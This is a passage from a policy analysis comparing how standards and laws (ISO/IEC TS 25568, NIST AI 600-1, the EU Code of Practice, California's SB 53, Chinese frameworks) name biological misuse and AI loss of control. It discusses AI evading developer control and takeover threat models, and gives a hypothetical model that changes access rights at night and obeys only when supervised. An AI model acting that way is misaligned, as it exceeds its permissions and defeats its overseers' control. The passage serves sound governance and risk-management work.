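This comes close to the fourth strength, a requirement with a threshold, but the Code requires providers to set the threshold themselves. Two providers could each report that a model is below their critical tier for biology, even if one has set its tier far higher than the other. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, criticises providers' considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Methods, baselines and formats differ,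 so the AI Office cannot easily compare companies. GovAI recommends a standardised format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold.

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk are binding. Providers can rely on the chapter to comply with those obligations, according to the European Commission (2025). GovAI says the Code also influences how the Commission views companies that have not signed it and comply in some other way.

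Under one recital, signatories may be able to rely on international standards, but only to the extent that those standards cover the chapter's provisions. An ISO standard with no method for biological misuse or loss of control would therefore be of little use to them for either risk.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California has put both risks into a statute. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

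- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Unlike the European chapter, the statute sets a minimum level of harm. A model that escapes its developer's control poses no catastrophic risk under the Act if it could not plausibly cause losses on this scale. The definition also excludes information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from somewhere other than a foundation model.

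The Act's main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars, including affiliates. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the measures it takes, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. As in Europe, the company chooses the thresholds. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to a million dollars.

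The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. ISO/IEC TS 25568 could therefore play a role under California's law, but a limited one, because developers must describe their approach and can comply by explaining which parts of a standard they use. If the published ISO text covered the two risks as little as the 2024 outline did, a developer could truthfully report that it follows international guidance on generative AI and still need to find its methods for both risks elsewhere. A separate US project to write a standard for frontier AI might eventually supply those methods.

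New York followed California in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53, with a start date of 1 January 2027. That month, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not by itself remove either law's definitions, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

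### A European standard for AI systems in general

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The Code does not apply to these systems. A draft European standard, prEN 18228, would support risk management for them (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The European standards organisations opened it for enquiry on 7 May 2026, one day before SC 42 opened its committee draft for comment, and they expect to publish it in March 2027. If the Commission then officially cites the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

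The draft's scope, table of contents and definitions do not mention biological misuse or loss of control. Annex A, which has about five pages of example hazards and harms, may mention either one, but it is informative, so it imposes no requirements.

A provider could still cover both risks under the draft's general definitions. The definition of risk comes from Guide 51, and the definition of harm adds interference with fundamental rights to injury and damage to health. The draft is explicitly not for managing risks to the organisation itself, so a provider cannot leave out an outbreak on the ground that nobody would sue. A note to the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse says that misuse can be intentional. This partly settles whether a terrorist's plan could count, although a provider would still have to find it foreseeable.

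The provision in prEN 18228 closest to loss of control is a reference to a companion standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which prEN 18228 treats as partly binding on its users. But oversight of a recruitment tool mostly means that a person can question its scores, and doesn't usually include planning for a tool that resists oversight.

The omission is easier to defend here than in a text on generative AI. The process starts from a system's intended purpose, and few makers of recruitment software could usefully assess risks from pathogens. The general-purpose model inside such a product may well pose both risks, but the AI Act makes the model's provider responsible for them. ISO/IEC TS 25568 does not divide responsibility this way, since it is meant to cover both the model's developer and the company that builds a product on it.

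### China names both risks in a framework but not in its service standard

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the main exception to the pattern of naming loss of control only for frontier developers. It comes from TC260, the cybersecurity committee of SAC, which also proposed ISO/IEC TS 25568. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* appeared in September 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that version already raised the possibility that malicious actors would gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and mentioned an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness beyond human control.

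TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that at its core, the framework pairs nearly thirty risks with technical countermeasures. The new version covers weapons in more detail. According to China Daily (2025), it notes that developers train models on broad datasets, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework warns that extremists and terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. One countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. This addresses only part of the risk, because it would not affect the documents a model looks up later.

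The framework labels this risk "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. A search of the English text for "loss of control" may therefore lead to a passage on weapons proliferation instead of one on AI systems that escape their operators. The framework also covers such systems, but in different words. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that humans should keep final decision-making authority, backed by a system of human control at critical stages. The countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

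*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of loss of control over AI in the Chinese literature. It notes that the term, used generally, can mean either that a thing stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Ordinary software bugs would fit the first sense, and only the second is close to the European definition.

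Both risks barely reach the third strength in version 2.0, because each has a countermeasure but very little guidance on analysis. The framework also introduces a scale for grading AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards office in China, lists its five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is and on how, where and how widely people use it. These factors apply to AI risks in general and do not measure biological uplift.

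The framework is not binding. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have more reason to care about a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for such services and took effect in November 2025. Its annex lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates core socialist values
- discriminatory content
- commercial violations
- infringement of other people's rights
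- failure to meet the special needs of certain services, such as accuracy in medical information

Neither biological weapons nor loss of control has an entry of its own. The 2024 document that the standard replaced mentioned both in its opening provisions, which told providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons. But its list of 31 risks that providers had to test for included neither. For the listed risks, it set pass marks. At least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable, and a model had to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions in a test bank. Chinese drafters have therefore used the fourth strength for content that the authorities consider harmful, but not for catastrophic risks.

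This fits Sheehan and Singer's view that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. They also expect China to turn its framework into binding standards faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a plan for a system of AI safety standards within four months of version 1.0, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. One of the Chinese national body's own committees has already named the two risks, which is a reason not to assume that the body would oppose naming them at ISO. There is no public information on whether its delegates have argued for either.

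### The same two cases under different definitions

The differences in wording are clearest in two cases from the discussion of the ISO outline, the novice and the model that manages servers.

Suppose the chat assistant gives the novice nothing secret, but collects scattered public facts about a biological agent, puts them in order and explains why the last attempt failed. NIST's category clearly covers this, because it includes the synthesis of public knowledge for people without training. The European definition would cover it if it significantly lowered the barrier, although the duty would fall on the firm that built the model, not the small company that offers the assistant. In California, the case is arguable. The exclusion for public information may apply to the facts, since each is available elsewhere in a similar form, but it probably doesn't apply to the diagnosis of the failed attempt,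 which may well count as expert-level assistance. The drafters of a standard would need to decide whether they mean information or help, because most of the disagreement in such a case is about that distinction.

The logistics firm's model changes access rights at night, when nobody is supervising it, and the engineers revoke its access in the morning. They can still shut it down, but the European definition also covers a model that people can no longer reliably direct, and one that follows instructions only under supervision arguably fits. Under California's statute, the model's behaviour would count as evading its user's control, but the statute also requires a foreseeable risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which a night of altered permissions at a logistics firm is unlikely to create. The G7 entry would not apply because the model neither copied itself nor trained another.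 NIST's profile contains advice on deactivation that the firm could use, but it has no category in which to record the incident.

A company could therefore have lost control of a model under the European text and have nothing to report under the others. The concept can still be useful, but an ISO annex that listed "loss of control" without defining it would leave its users to choose between quite different meanings.

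### The lists side by side

Agreement among these lists is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Act borrowed from the G7 code, the EU's Code of Practice builds on the AI Act, and the ISO outline shares phrases with NIST's profile. Several official bodies have judged biological misuse serious enough to name, but they did not reach that judgement independently, and its presence on their lists does not show how large the risk is.

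The official texts with the strongest provisions on loss of control apply to companies that train very large models. Texts for a general audience tend to name only biological misuse or neither risk, although China's framework names both, with little detail. None of the texts sets a level of biological capability or autonomy at which a developer must act. If the ISO committee named both risks at the second or third strength, it could borrow official wording. At the fourth, it would have to set a threshold that EU and California regulators have so far left to the companies.

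| Text | Biological misuse | Loss of control | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 25568, 2024 outline | Named as "CBRN knowledge" and "CBRN info"; first strength, partway to the second | Named as "uncontrollable model autonomy"; second strength | Any organisation that develops or uses generative AI; voluntary |
| NIST AI 600-1 (2024) | Named as "CBRN Information or Capabilities"; third strength | Not named; one action on deactivating systems | Any organisation that develops or uses generative AI; voluntary |
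| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Named under CBRN; fourth strength in form, but the provider sets the tiers | Named as "loss of control"; fourth strength in form, but the provider sets the tiers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; voluntary, with binding duties behind it |
| prEN 18228, 2026 draft | Not named in the scope, contents or definitions | Not named in the scope, contents or definitions | Providers of AI systems, in support of the AI Act; voluntary |
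| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Named as loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities; third strength, with little on analysis | Named as a loss of human control; third strength, with little on analysis | Developers, users and regulators of AI in general; not binding |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | No entry among the 31 risks | No entry among the 31 risks | Providers of generative-AI services to the public in China |
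| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Named under CBRN; second strength | Named only in part, as self-replication and training other models; second strength | Developers of the most advanced AI systems; voluntary |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Named as expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon; fourth strength in form, but the developer sets the capability thresholds | Named as evading the control of the developer or user; fourth strength in form, but the developer sets the capability thresholds | Mainly large frontier developers; binding |

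## The case for naming both risks

NIST's draft profile for generative AI, published in spring 2024, had an entry for CBRN but none for loss of control. Several groups asked NIST to add one. Other researchers had already begun writing text on catastrophic risks for standards committees to adopt. Most of the public case for naming both risks comes from these requests and the proposed text. They were written mainly for NIST and the drafters of European rules, but the arguments apply equally to ISO.

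### What the proponents asked for

Six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit, commented on the draft in their own names. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) proposed adding six risks to NIST's twelve: labour automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, election interference and loss of control. They used "loss of control" to mean that people might lose meaningful control of increasingly autonomous systems, which could then pursue goals at odds with human values. They did not need to argue for adding biological misuse, because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks were already first on the list.

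*What's Missing From NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI?* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, criticized the same draft more bluntly. It argued that no list of generative AI's harms is complete unless it at least mentions takeover, meaning that AI systems permanently escape human control and pursue their own goals at people's expense. This is narrower than loss of control, which people might reverse. The paper also argued that text generators are relevant to takeover because a system that can write an essay can also write a strategic plan, which an AI agent can carry out. The group expected agents to become as common as chatbots within a few years, and that prediction has held up well. NIST added neither loss of control nor takeover to the final profile.

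A team at the University of California, Berkeley, had started earlier. NIST had said that it needed practical guidance on catastrophic risks, not just principles, and the team assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write it. So the team wrote passages for NIST to put into its general AI framework, in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). The paper listed factors that could lead to catastrophe for society, such as simultaneous failures across critical infrastructure, high-impact misuse and badly specified goals. The list did not name biological weapons or loss of control.

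The standards profile that grew out of this work includes both risks. Version 1.1 of *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) lists CBRN weapons among the high-impact misuses and has a separate entry for "loss of understanding and control." The profile is mainly for developers of the largest models. Barrett and colleagues expect minimal costs for companies that build on someone else's model, and they do not expect makers of small, narrow systems to use the profile.

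The AI Standards Lab, a research group, did the most to make drafters' work easy. Its catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), consists of self-contained entries in the public domain, so anyone can copy or change the text without attribution. A delegate to SC 42 could paste the entry on CBRN weapons straight into a comment on the committee draft. That entry explains how a model might help someone make them, for instance by troubleshooting a chemical process, and warns that users can get round filters. A separate entry covers the misuse of drug-discovery models to find toxins.

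A committee would still have to check whether the catalogue's 2024 statement that current systems give weapon-makers no significant help remains true. It would also have to decide when an organisation should use a measure, because the entries deliberately leave that out.

### Five arguments

The case for naming both risks comes down to five arguments.

1. Users of a standard tend to overlook risks that it does not list, and they cannot treat a risk that they have overlooked. So a standard should list the gravest risks, including these two.
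2. An organisation looks for threats to its own objectives. A biological attack or an AI system outside anyone's control would mostly hurt other people. So the organisation will miss both risks unless the standard points them out.
3. An auditor can check conduct only against a written text. Almost any list of risks satisfies a general instruction to identify risks. So a company can ignore both risks and pass, unless the text names them.
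4. No single company sees enough of a rare risk to learn much about it. Companies and governments can pool their findings only if they mean the same thing by the same label. So a standard should supply the labels.
5. Legislators, courts and insurers borrow from standards, and whatever a standard leaves out is missing from what they borrow. So a standard that omits the two risks will leave gaps in the law.

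Some of these arguments justify a category with its own analysis and controls, while others justify only a sentence in the standard.

### Overlooked risks

Gipiškis and colleagues say the main difficulty in identifying risks is making sure that none are missed. People are fallible, so safety engineers use several tools at once, including hiring specialists who know the literature and past incidents, and going through a checklist. Gipiškis and colleagues write that a checklist will "significantly lower the probability that a risk is overlooked", and they present this as ordinary engineering practice. It may hold less well for companies that use AI standards.

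The checklist matters most to companies that cannot afford specialists, such as a small firm that offers a chat assistant, because a line in an annex may be the only reason anyone there thinks about pathogens.

But if people overlook whatever is not on the list, adding two famous risks could also lead them to miss a third that nobody has thought of yet. A fuller list may persuade them that it is complete, and they would then stop looking sooner. Gipiškis and colleagues recognize this danger and warn that neither their catalogue nor anything derived from it is exhaustive.

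The risk of false completeness is a good objection to lists in general, but it is a poor reason to leave out these two entries. The ISO outline already lists many objectives and risk sources, so its users will be working through a list whatever the committee decides about biology. Omitting a risk from a list that long can mislead readers, who may assume the drafters considered it and dismissed it. The better protection against false completeness is a separate instruction to keep looking for risks, such as the process for monitoring emerging risks that Murray and colleagues recommended to NIST.

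The argument therefore supports the second strength of naming, which is listing both risks. A passing mention in an introduction would have much less effect, because people who carry out a risk assessment work through the annexes and may never reread the introduction.

### Harm to outsiders

Barrett and colleagues noted in 2022 that AI designers may see catastrophic risks as outside their organisation's usual scope, especially if the organisation focuses on common events or on consequences to itself. ISO's definition of risk permits this narrow view.

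The same authors raise the objection that a company that looks after its own interests properly should find the risk anyway, because harm to society tends to come back to the company through lost sales, a damaged reputation and lawsuits. This is true only up to a point, because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. Once the harm is catastrophic, additional harm no longer counts against the firm's own objectives.

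*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies the harm differently. It separates risks whose consequences stay mostly with the people involved in an activity from those that spill over to others, and puts CBRN risks in the first group. This is hard to reconcile with Chin's description of the consequence as mass injury and loss of life, because most victims of a released pathogen would have had nothing to do with the activity that produced it.

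The premises of this argument are sound, but they do not establish its conclusion. If organisations ignore harm to outsiders, the direct remedy is to tell them to consider it, as Guide 51 does. One general sentence would cover biological attacks, loss of control and every other danger to the public. In the 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues take this general approach when they advise developers to set limits that reflect broadly recognised notions of unacceptable risk to society as well as their own risk tolerance. A proponent of naming can reply that a company that has agreed to consider harm to everyone must still think of the risk of a biological attack. That is true, but it repeats the argument about overlooked risks.

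The remedy would be easy to apply in ISO/IEC TS 25568 because ISO says the document's scope already includes a set of objectives. A clear public safety objective would address the concern about outsiders, with loss of control and bioterrorism mentioned briefly as examples.

### A catastrophe that scores lower than a nuisance

A company can list biological misuse, agree to count the victims, and still rank the risk near the bottom. Many organisations rank risks on a five-by-five matrix, scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores.

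In an invented example, the firm with the chat assistant compares two risks. The first is that a user causes an outbreak with the assistant's help. The firm puts the chance of this at one in ten thousand each year and estimates a hundred thousand deaths if it happens. The second is wrong tax advice, which the assistant gives to a hundred customers a year at a cost of a thousand euros each. To express both risks in euros, the firm values a death prevented at three million euros.

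| Risk | Likelihood score | Impact score | Matrix score | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 deaths, or €30 million |
| Wrong tax advice | 5 | 2 | 10 | €100,000 |

The matrix rates the tax advice as twice as serious as the outbreak, although the outbreak's expected harm is 300 times larger. The scores are only ranks, and multiplying them discards the size of the gaps between them. The likelihood score falls from 5 for the tax advice to 1 for the outbreak, while the real frequency falls by a factor of a million. The impact score rises from 2 to 5, while the real damage rises by a factor of 300 million, from a thousand euros to 300 billion.

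An obvious objection is that nobody knows the chance is one in ten thousand. A member of the European working group on AI risk management made a broader objection in the GPT-4 period. Carmakers rate a car's parts by severity, exposure and controllability, but *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* argues that this analysis cannot be done for language models, because nobody understands their capabilities well enough to say how bad a failure could be.

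In this example, though, the ranking holds even if the outbreak's probability is very uncertain. The outbreak has the lower expected harm only if its yearly chance is below about one in three million. A sceptic may believe that it is, or may distrust any method in which a huge imagined loss outweighs everything else. Either view is defensible, but the matrix gives the outbreak a low score without anyone having argued for either.

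The Berkeley team has two remedies. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues told users "Do not only focus on what seem like the most likely scenarios" and warned them not to ignore scenarios they cannot yet measure. They also offered a five-level impact scale, adapted from NIST's guide to assessing information-security risks. But its highest level covers any event with multiple severe effects, and a major financial loss and a death each count as severe, so a factory fire could be rated as high as a pandemic. In the 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues partly fix this by suggesting that developers who have used the scale consider estimating deaths or lost years of healthy life, which can show that one scenario is orders of magnitude worse than another.

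Naming a risk does not correct the way it is scored. If a standard lists biological misuse without guidance on how to analyze it, a company could record it in its risk register and still rank it below incorrect tax advice. The standard needs either a separate category for the risk, with its own analysis and controls, or a general rule that any event with the highest impact score gets a separate review. The general rule would be shorter and would also cover catastrophes that nobody has named.

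### What an auditor can check

One criterion the Berkeley team used to choose draft passages to offer NIST was that the guidance be measurable "or at least documentable". Barrett and colleagues explain that a programmer's automated test or an auditor reading the records should be able to verify it. This modest requirement suits risks with little data, because an auditor can check whether a company followed a stated process for considering an outbreak, even though the auditor may be unable to estimate how likely one is.

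The standard's wording affects what an auditor can ask of the firm with the chat assistant. If the standard only requires the firm to identify risks, the firm can show a risk register with a dozen sensible entries on privacy and wrong answers, and the auditor has no grounds to object. If biological misuse has its own line in an annex, the auditor can ask how the firm addressed it. If biological misuse has a full category, the auditor can ask to see the test results, and ask who did the testing and what they compared the assistant with.

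For loss of control, the auditor could ask who has the authority to shut the system down and when they last tested the shutdown. Checking this takes an afternoon and doesn't require a theory of machine intentions.

An entry also needs to be narrow enough for one person to be responsible for it. Murray and colleagues told NIST that a risk is hard to manage as a single item if its parts need wholly different measures. Their example was the draft's category on how people and AI systems work together, which grouped people's aversion to automation with models' ability to deceive. The same advice applies to the ISO outline, which puts CBRN information under the same objective as phishing.

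The weakness of naming both risks is box-ticking. A company can write "biological misuse: not applicable" without assessing the risk, and an auditor who knows no biology will accept it. The entry may then give customers false reassurance. Gipiškis and colleagues use "safetywashing" for efforts that look like safety work and displace the real work.

A proponent can fairly answer that a false statement is more useful than silence. If the firm has written "not applicable" and a journalist later gets the assistant to coach a novice, there is a dated document with a name on it. If the standard never required an answer, the firm can blame the standard. But such a record helps mostly after something has gone wrong. For an auditor to spot a lazy answer, the standard has to say what a good one contains. This argument therefore requires the third strength, and a passing mention of the risks is not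 enough.

### A shared label

Governments and researchers already use the two risks to make comparisons. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats loss of control and CBRN uplift as the two risk classes inherent to advanced general-purpose systems and absent from narrow ones. The paper uses fixed definitions, so it could compare twenty legal systems on the same question. Companies could similarly compare incidents and test results if they recorded them under common headings.

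However, companies can use the same heading to mean different things, and the literature defines loss of control in many ways. The mapping study includes systems that resist oversight, but also systems that recursively improve themselves, even if their operators can still switch them off. The Center for AI Policy means a permanent escape. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate catastrophic risks, and notes that frontier developers' capability tests typically address the sudden kind. If one company reports three cases of loss of control and another reports none, the second may be using a stricter definition, in which case the comparison would leave readers worse off than having none.

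Official definitions of loss of control differ, which is a reason for a standard to define the term. Standards committees are good at agreeing on definitions, and they could, for instance, distinguish a brief loss of control from one that people cannot readily reverse. Biological misuse is easier to define because the official definitions are closer together, but measuring the risk is still difficult. A finding of "low uplift" means little unless the reader knows whether the testers compared the model with a search engine or with last year's model.

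The need for common terms is growing as more committees take up the subject. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced a US framework that may cover biological threats, and the framework's drafters could easily choose different terms from SC 42's.

This argument requires a named entry with a definition, which is slightly more than the second strength. The standard would also have to describe the test to make test results comparable. Mentioning a risk without defining it would probably do harm, because more people would use the term without a shared understanding of what it means.

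### Gaps that pass into law

Voluntary guidance can acquire legal force. Barrett and colleagues expected that insurers and courts might treat reasonable use of NIST's AI framework as evidence of due care, much as companies already use NIST's cybersecurity framework. Regulators may also require an industry to comply with a particular standard. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, the Berkeley team's article in Tech Policy Press, calls for standards on safety and rights to become mandatory for developers of general-purpose models, with regulators empowered to enforce them.

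The Center for AI Policy reaches a similar conclusion, though it has less faith in voluntary standards. It predicts that many companies will recklessly ignore NIST's profiles, however complete they become, and it wants Congress to set minimum safety standards by law. On that view, naming a risk in a voluntary standard is useful mainly because legislators may later copy the language into law.

But legislators do not have to take their list of risks from a standard. California's SB 53 refers to international standards and still names both risks itself. The EU also acted without waiting for ISO. Parliaments that care about the two risks can name them in law, and an annex would do little to persuade the others.

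Frontier-AI laws place their main duties on a few large developers. Suppose someone sues a small firm over its chat assistant after a biological attack. No frontier statute applies to the firm, so the court asks what a reasonable company would have done, and the firm cites the international guidance on generative AI. If that guidance doesn't mention biological misuse, the firm has a respectable defence that no legislator chose to give it.

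Even a passing mention of the two risks in a standard has some value, since it would make it harder for a firm to claim that nobody could have foreseen an attack. Later laws can also pick up a short phrase, as the AI Act did with the G7's wording on self-replicating models. But if a law requires companies to comply with the standard, a mention in the introduction gives them nothing to comply with. The standard would then need a separate category for each risk, with measures that a company can carry out and a regulator can verify.

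## The case against naming the two risks in a general standard

Hardly anyone has argued in print that ISO should keep loss of control and biological misuse out of ISO/IEC TS 25568. Most of the published objections concern the EU's Code of Practice, whose drafters argued with companies and campaigners for months over which risks to list. Several objectors cared more about adding other risks than removing these two. Their arguments are still relevant to the ISO text to varying degrees, as are a few objections that nobody seems to have published.

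### Little settled practice to record

A standards committee normally writes down what competent people already do. Hallensleben explains that standards work in a new field usually starts only once research has reached some maturity and stability, which generative AI had not. In late 2024 Hallensleben thought model capabilities might be levelling off, but they have since risen steeply, so the field is no closer to settled. Roberts and Ziosi go further and want bodies such as ISO to work on well-established "trailing-edge" problems rather than target specific emergent risks.

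Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models and datasets, applied this argument to the two risks. In its comments on the Code's third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), the company accepted cyber offence as a compulsory risk because developers can measure it against plausible scenarios. On biology, it cited a study that found no immediate risk from current language models and called for more rigorous methods. It described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario than to a hazard". It also complained that developers had no scientific consensus to follow for showing due diligence on either risk. Small open developers depend on methods that others have shared and checked, whereas a large company can always produce some results that look relevant.

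The Code's drafters used a less demanding test. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) defined "established practice" to mean that a provider, scientist or other body had shown that *aspects* of a risk can be assessed. Both risks probably pass that test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares developers' published safety frameworks, including those of OpenAI and xAI, with the Code's four compulsory risks. A committee could also start from some of the text in the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues. But the frameworks differ from company to company, so they do not amount to a settled practice.

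If the committee applied the maturity argument strictly, it would have to abandon the whole document, because generative AI itself is unsettled. Yet Technical Specifications exist for unsettled subjects. The argument is strong against setting a threshold, since nobody can point to an agreed one, and fairly strong against prescribing a particular uplift test. It has little force against naming the risks in an annex. Hugging Face suggested that, at least until a review two years later, the drafters move the two risks to the optional list, which would still name them.

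### Users who can treat neither risk

Far more organisations use generative AI than train it. A hotel with a chatbot on its website cannot measure biological uplift, remove virology papers from the training data or find out why a model behaves differently under supervision. Nobody seems to have published this objection to the ISO text, but the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code took a similar view of that document. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's final chapter, they asked for obligations to apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The second draft also favoured risks that model providers can meaningfully assess.

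The burden of naming a risk depends heavily on what the standard requires organisations to do about it. Suppose 5,000 organisations adopt the ISO guidance and 20 of them train their own models. If each of the other 4,980 spends half an hour deciding what to do about biological misuse, that takes 2,490 hours in total. If each has to commission an uplift study for €200,000, the total cost is €996 million, mostly for repeated tests of the same few models.

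Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine and do not certify every vehicle built with it. This is a good reason for the developer to do the testing. But just as a carmaker still chooses the brakes, a company that deploys a model controls the accounts, logs and permissions.

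Some sceptics of catastrophic risk also see a large role for deployers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, because the purpose of a request is often unclear from the information available to the model. A phishing email, for instance, can look like ordinary marketing until someone sends it.

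Deployers also need information that they may not get unless they ask. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that, under that draft, model providers had to pass on very little about their training and testing data. The hotel could at least ask its supplier whether anyone had tested the model for biological misuse, and an entry in a standard might prompt it to ask.

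The objection therefore rules out giving every user the same duties, but a standard could still include a category with its own analysis and controls if the text divides the work between developers and deployers. The ISO outline already has a table for dividing this work, though it needs revision.

### A list that ends the search

ISO 31000 already covers every kind of risk, so its general process applies to both bioterrorism and loss of control. No published author appears to have argued that the ISO guidance should therefore leave them out. There is published support for a related worry, that users will stop looking for risks when they reach the end of a list.

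The Code's third draft required providers to assess four risks. They also had to consider other reasonably foreseeable risks, but were to select these for assessment only if they were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology said this actively dissuaded providers from looking at risks to fundamental rights. The Center's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from more than a dozen organisations and individuals, similarly said the draft had replaced a process of discovery with one of selection. Outside evaluators had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified, so no later check would catch a risk the provider had missed at the start.

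Those who favour naming can reply that companies tend to find convenient risks when they choose what to look for. The same analysis by the Center contains some evidence for this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess broadly described risks to society. An early review of their reports found that the platforms had concentrated on risks created by users and neglected those created by the design of their own services. These are only first-round reports from a different industry, but they give some reason to doubt that a general instruction will lead a company to its most awkward risks.

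The Code's drafters eventually combined the two methods by adding the four specified risks to those the provider identifies in its own search. The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires that search to consider incidents and near misses with similar models, how fast each harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. An ISO committee could do the same on a smaller scale, with an open search followed by a few mandatory entries. The objection is a good argument against any closed list, but it gives no reason to remove either risk from an open one.

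### Attention for bias, privacy and labour

The most widely shared objection is that work on dramatic risks takes effort away from ordinary ones. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), which comments on the first draft, warned that work on remote hazards would leave too few resources for risks with stronger evidence. Hugging Face was especially concerned about unintentional harm from companies that deploy immature systems on a huge scale. For example, someone could lose their unemployment benefit because a system wrongly summarized their legal situation. Hugging Face also suspected that the drafters had chosen their categories partly because large developers were already willing to work on them.

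Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves quickly. They think bias, job losses and concentrated power deserve attention now, and that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy. They accept that control is a problem, but think people can maintain it with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and limits on what a system may access. A committee that agreed with them could fill the ISO outline's empty clause on controls with these measures without using the phrase "loss of control".

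The Code's drafting history illustrates a dispute over which risks should get attention. The first draft listed six risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination and the automated use of AI in research. The second draft moved automated research under loss of human oversight, which left five. The later changes were more contentious.

| Version | Risks every provider had to assess | Other risks |
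|---|---|---|
| Second draft, winter 2024–25 | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Providers had to consider them; examples included privacy, abusive images and major accidents |
| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Optional, and now including discrimination |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Providers must search for them, with non-discrimination and privacy among the examples |

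The third draft demoted discrimination from the compulsory risks, as Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) note in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, date the change to the second draft, but that draft still lists discrimination among the compulsory risks.

The drafters gave several reasons for the change. They read the AI Act as limiting systemic risks to those that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities, and they thought other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, handled the rest better. They also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used.

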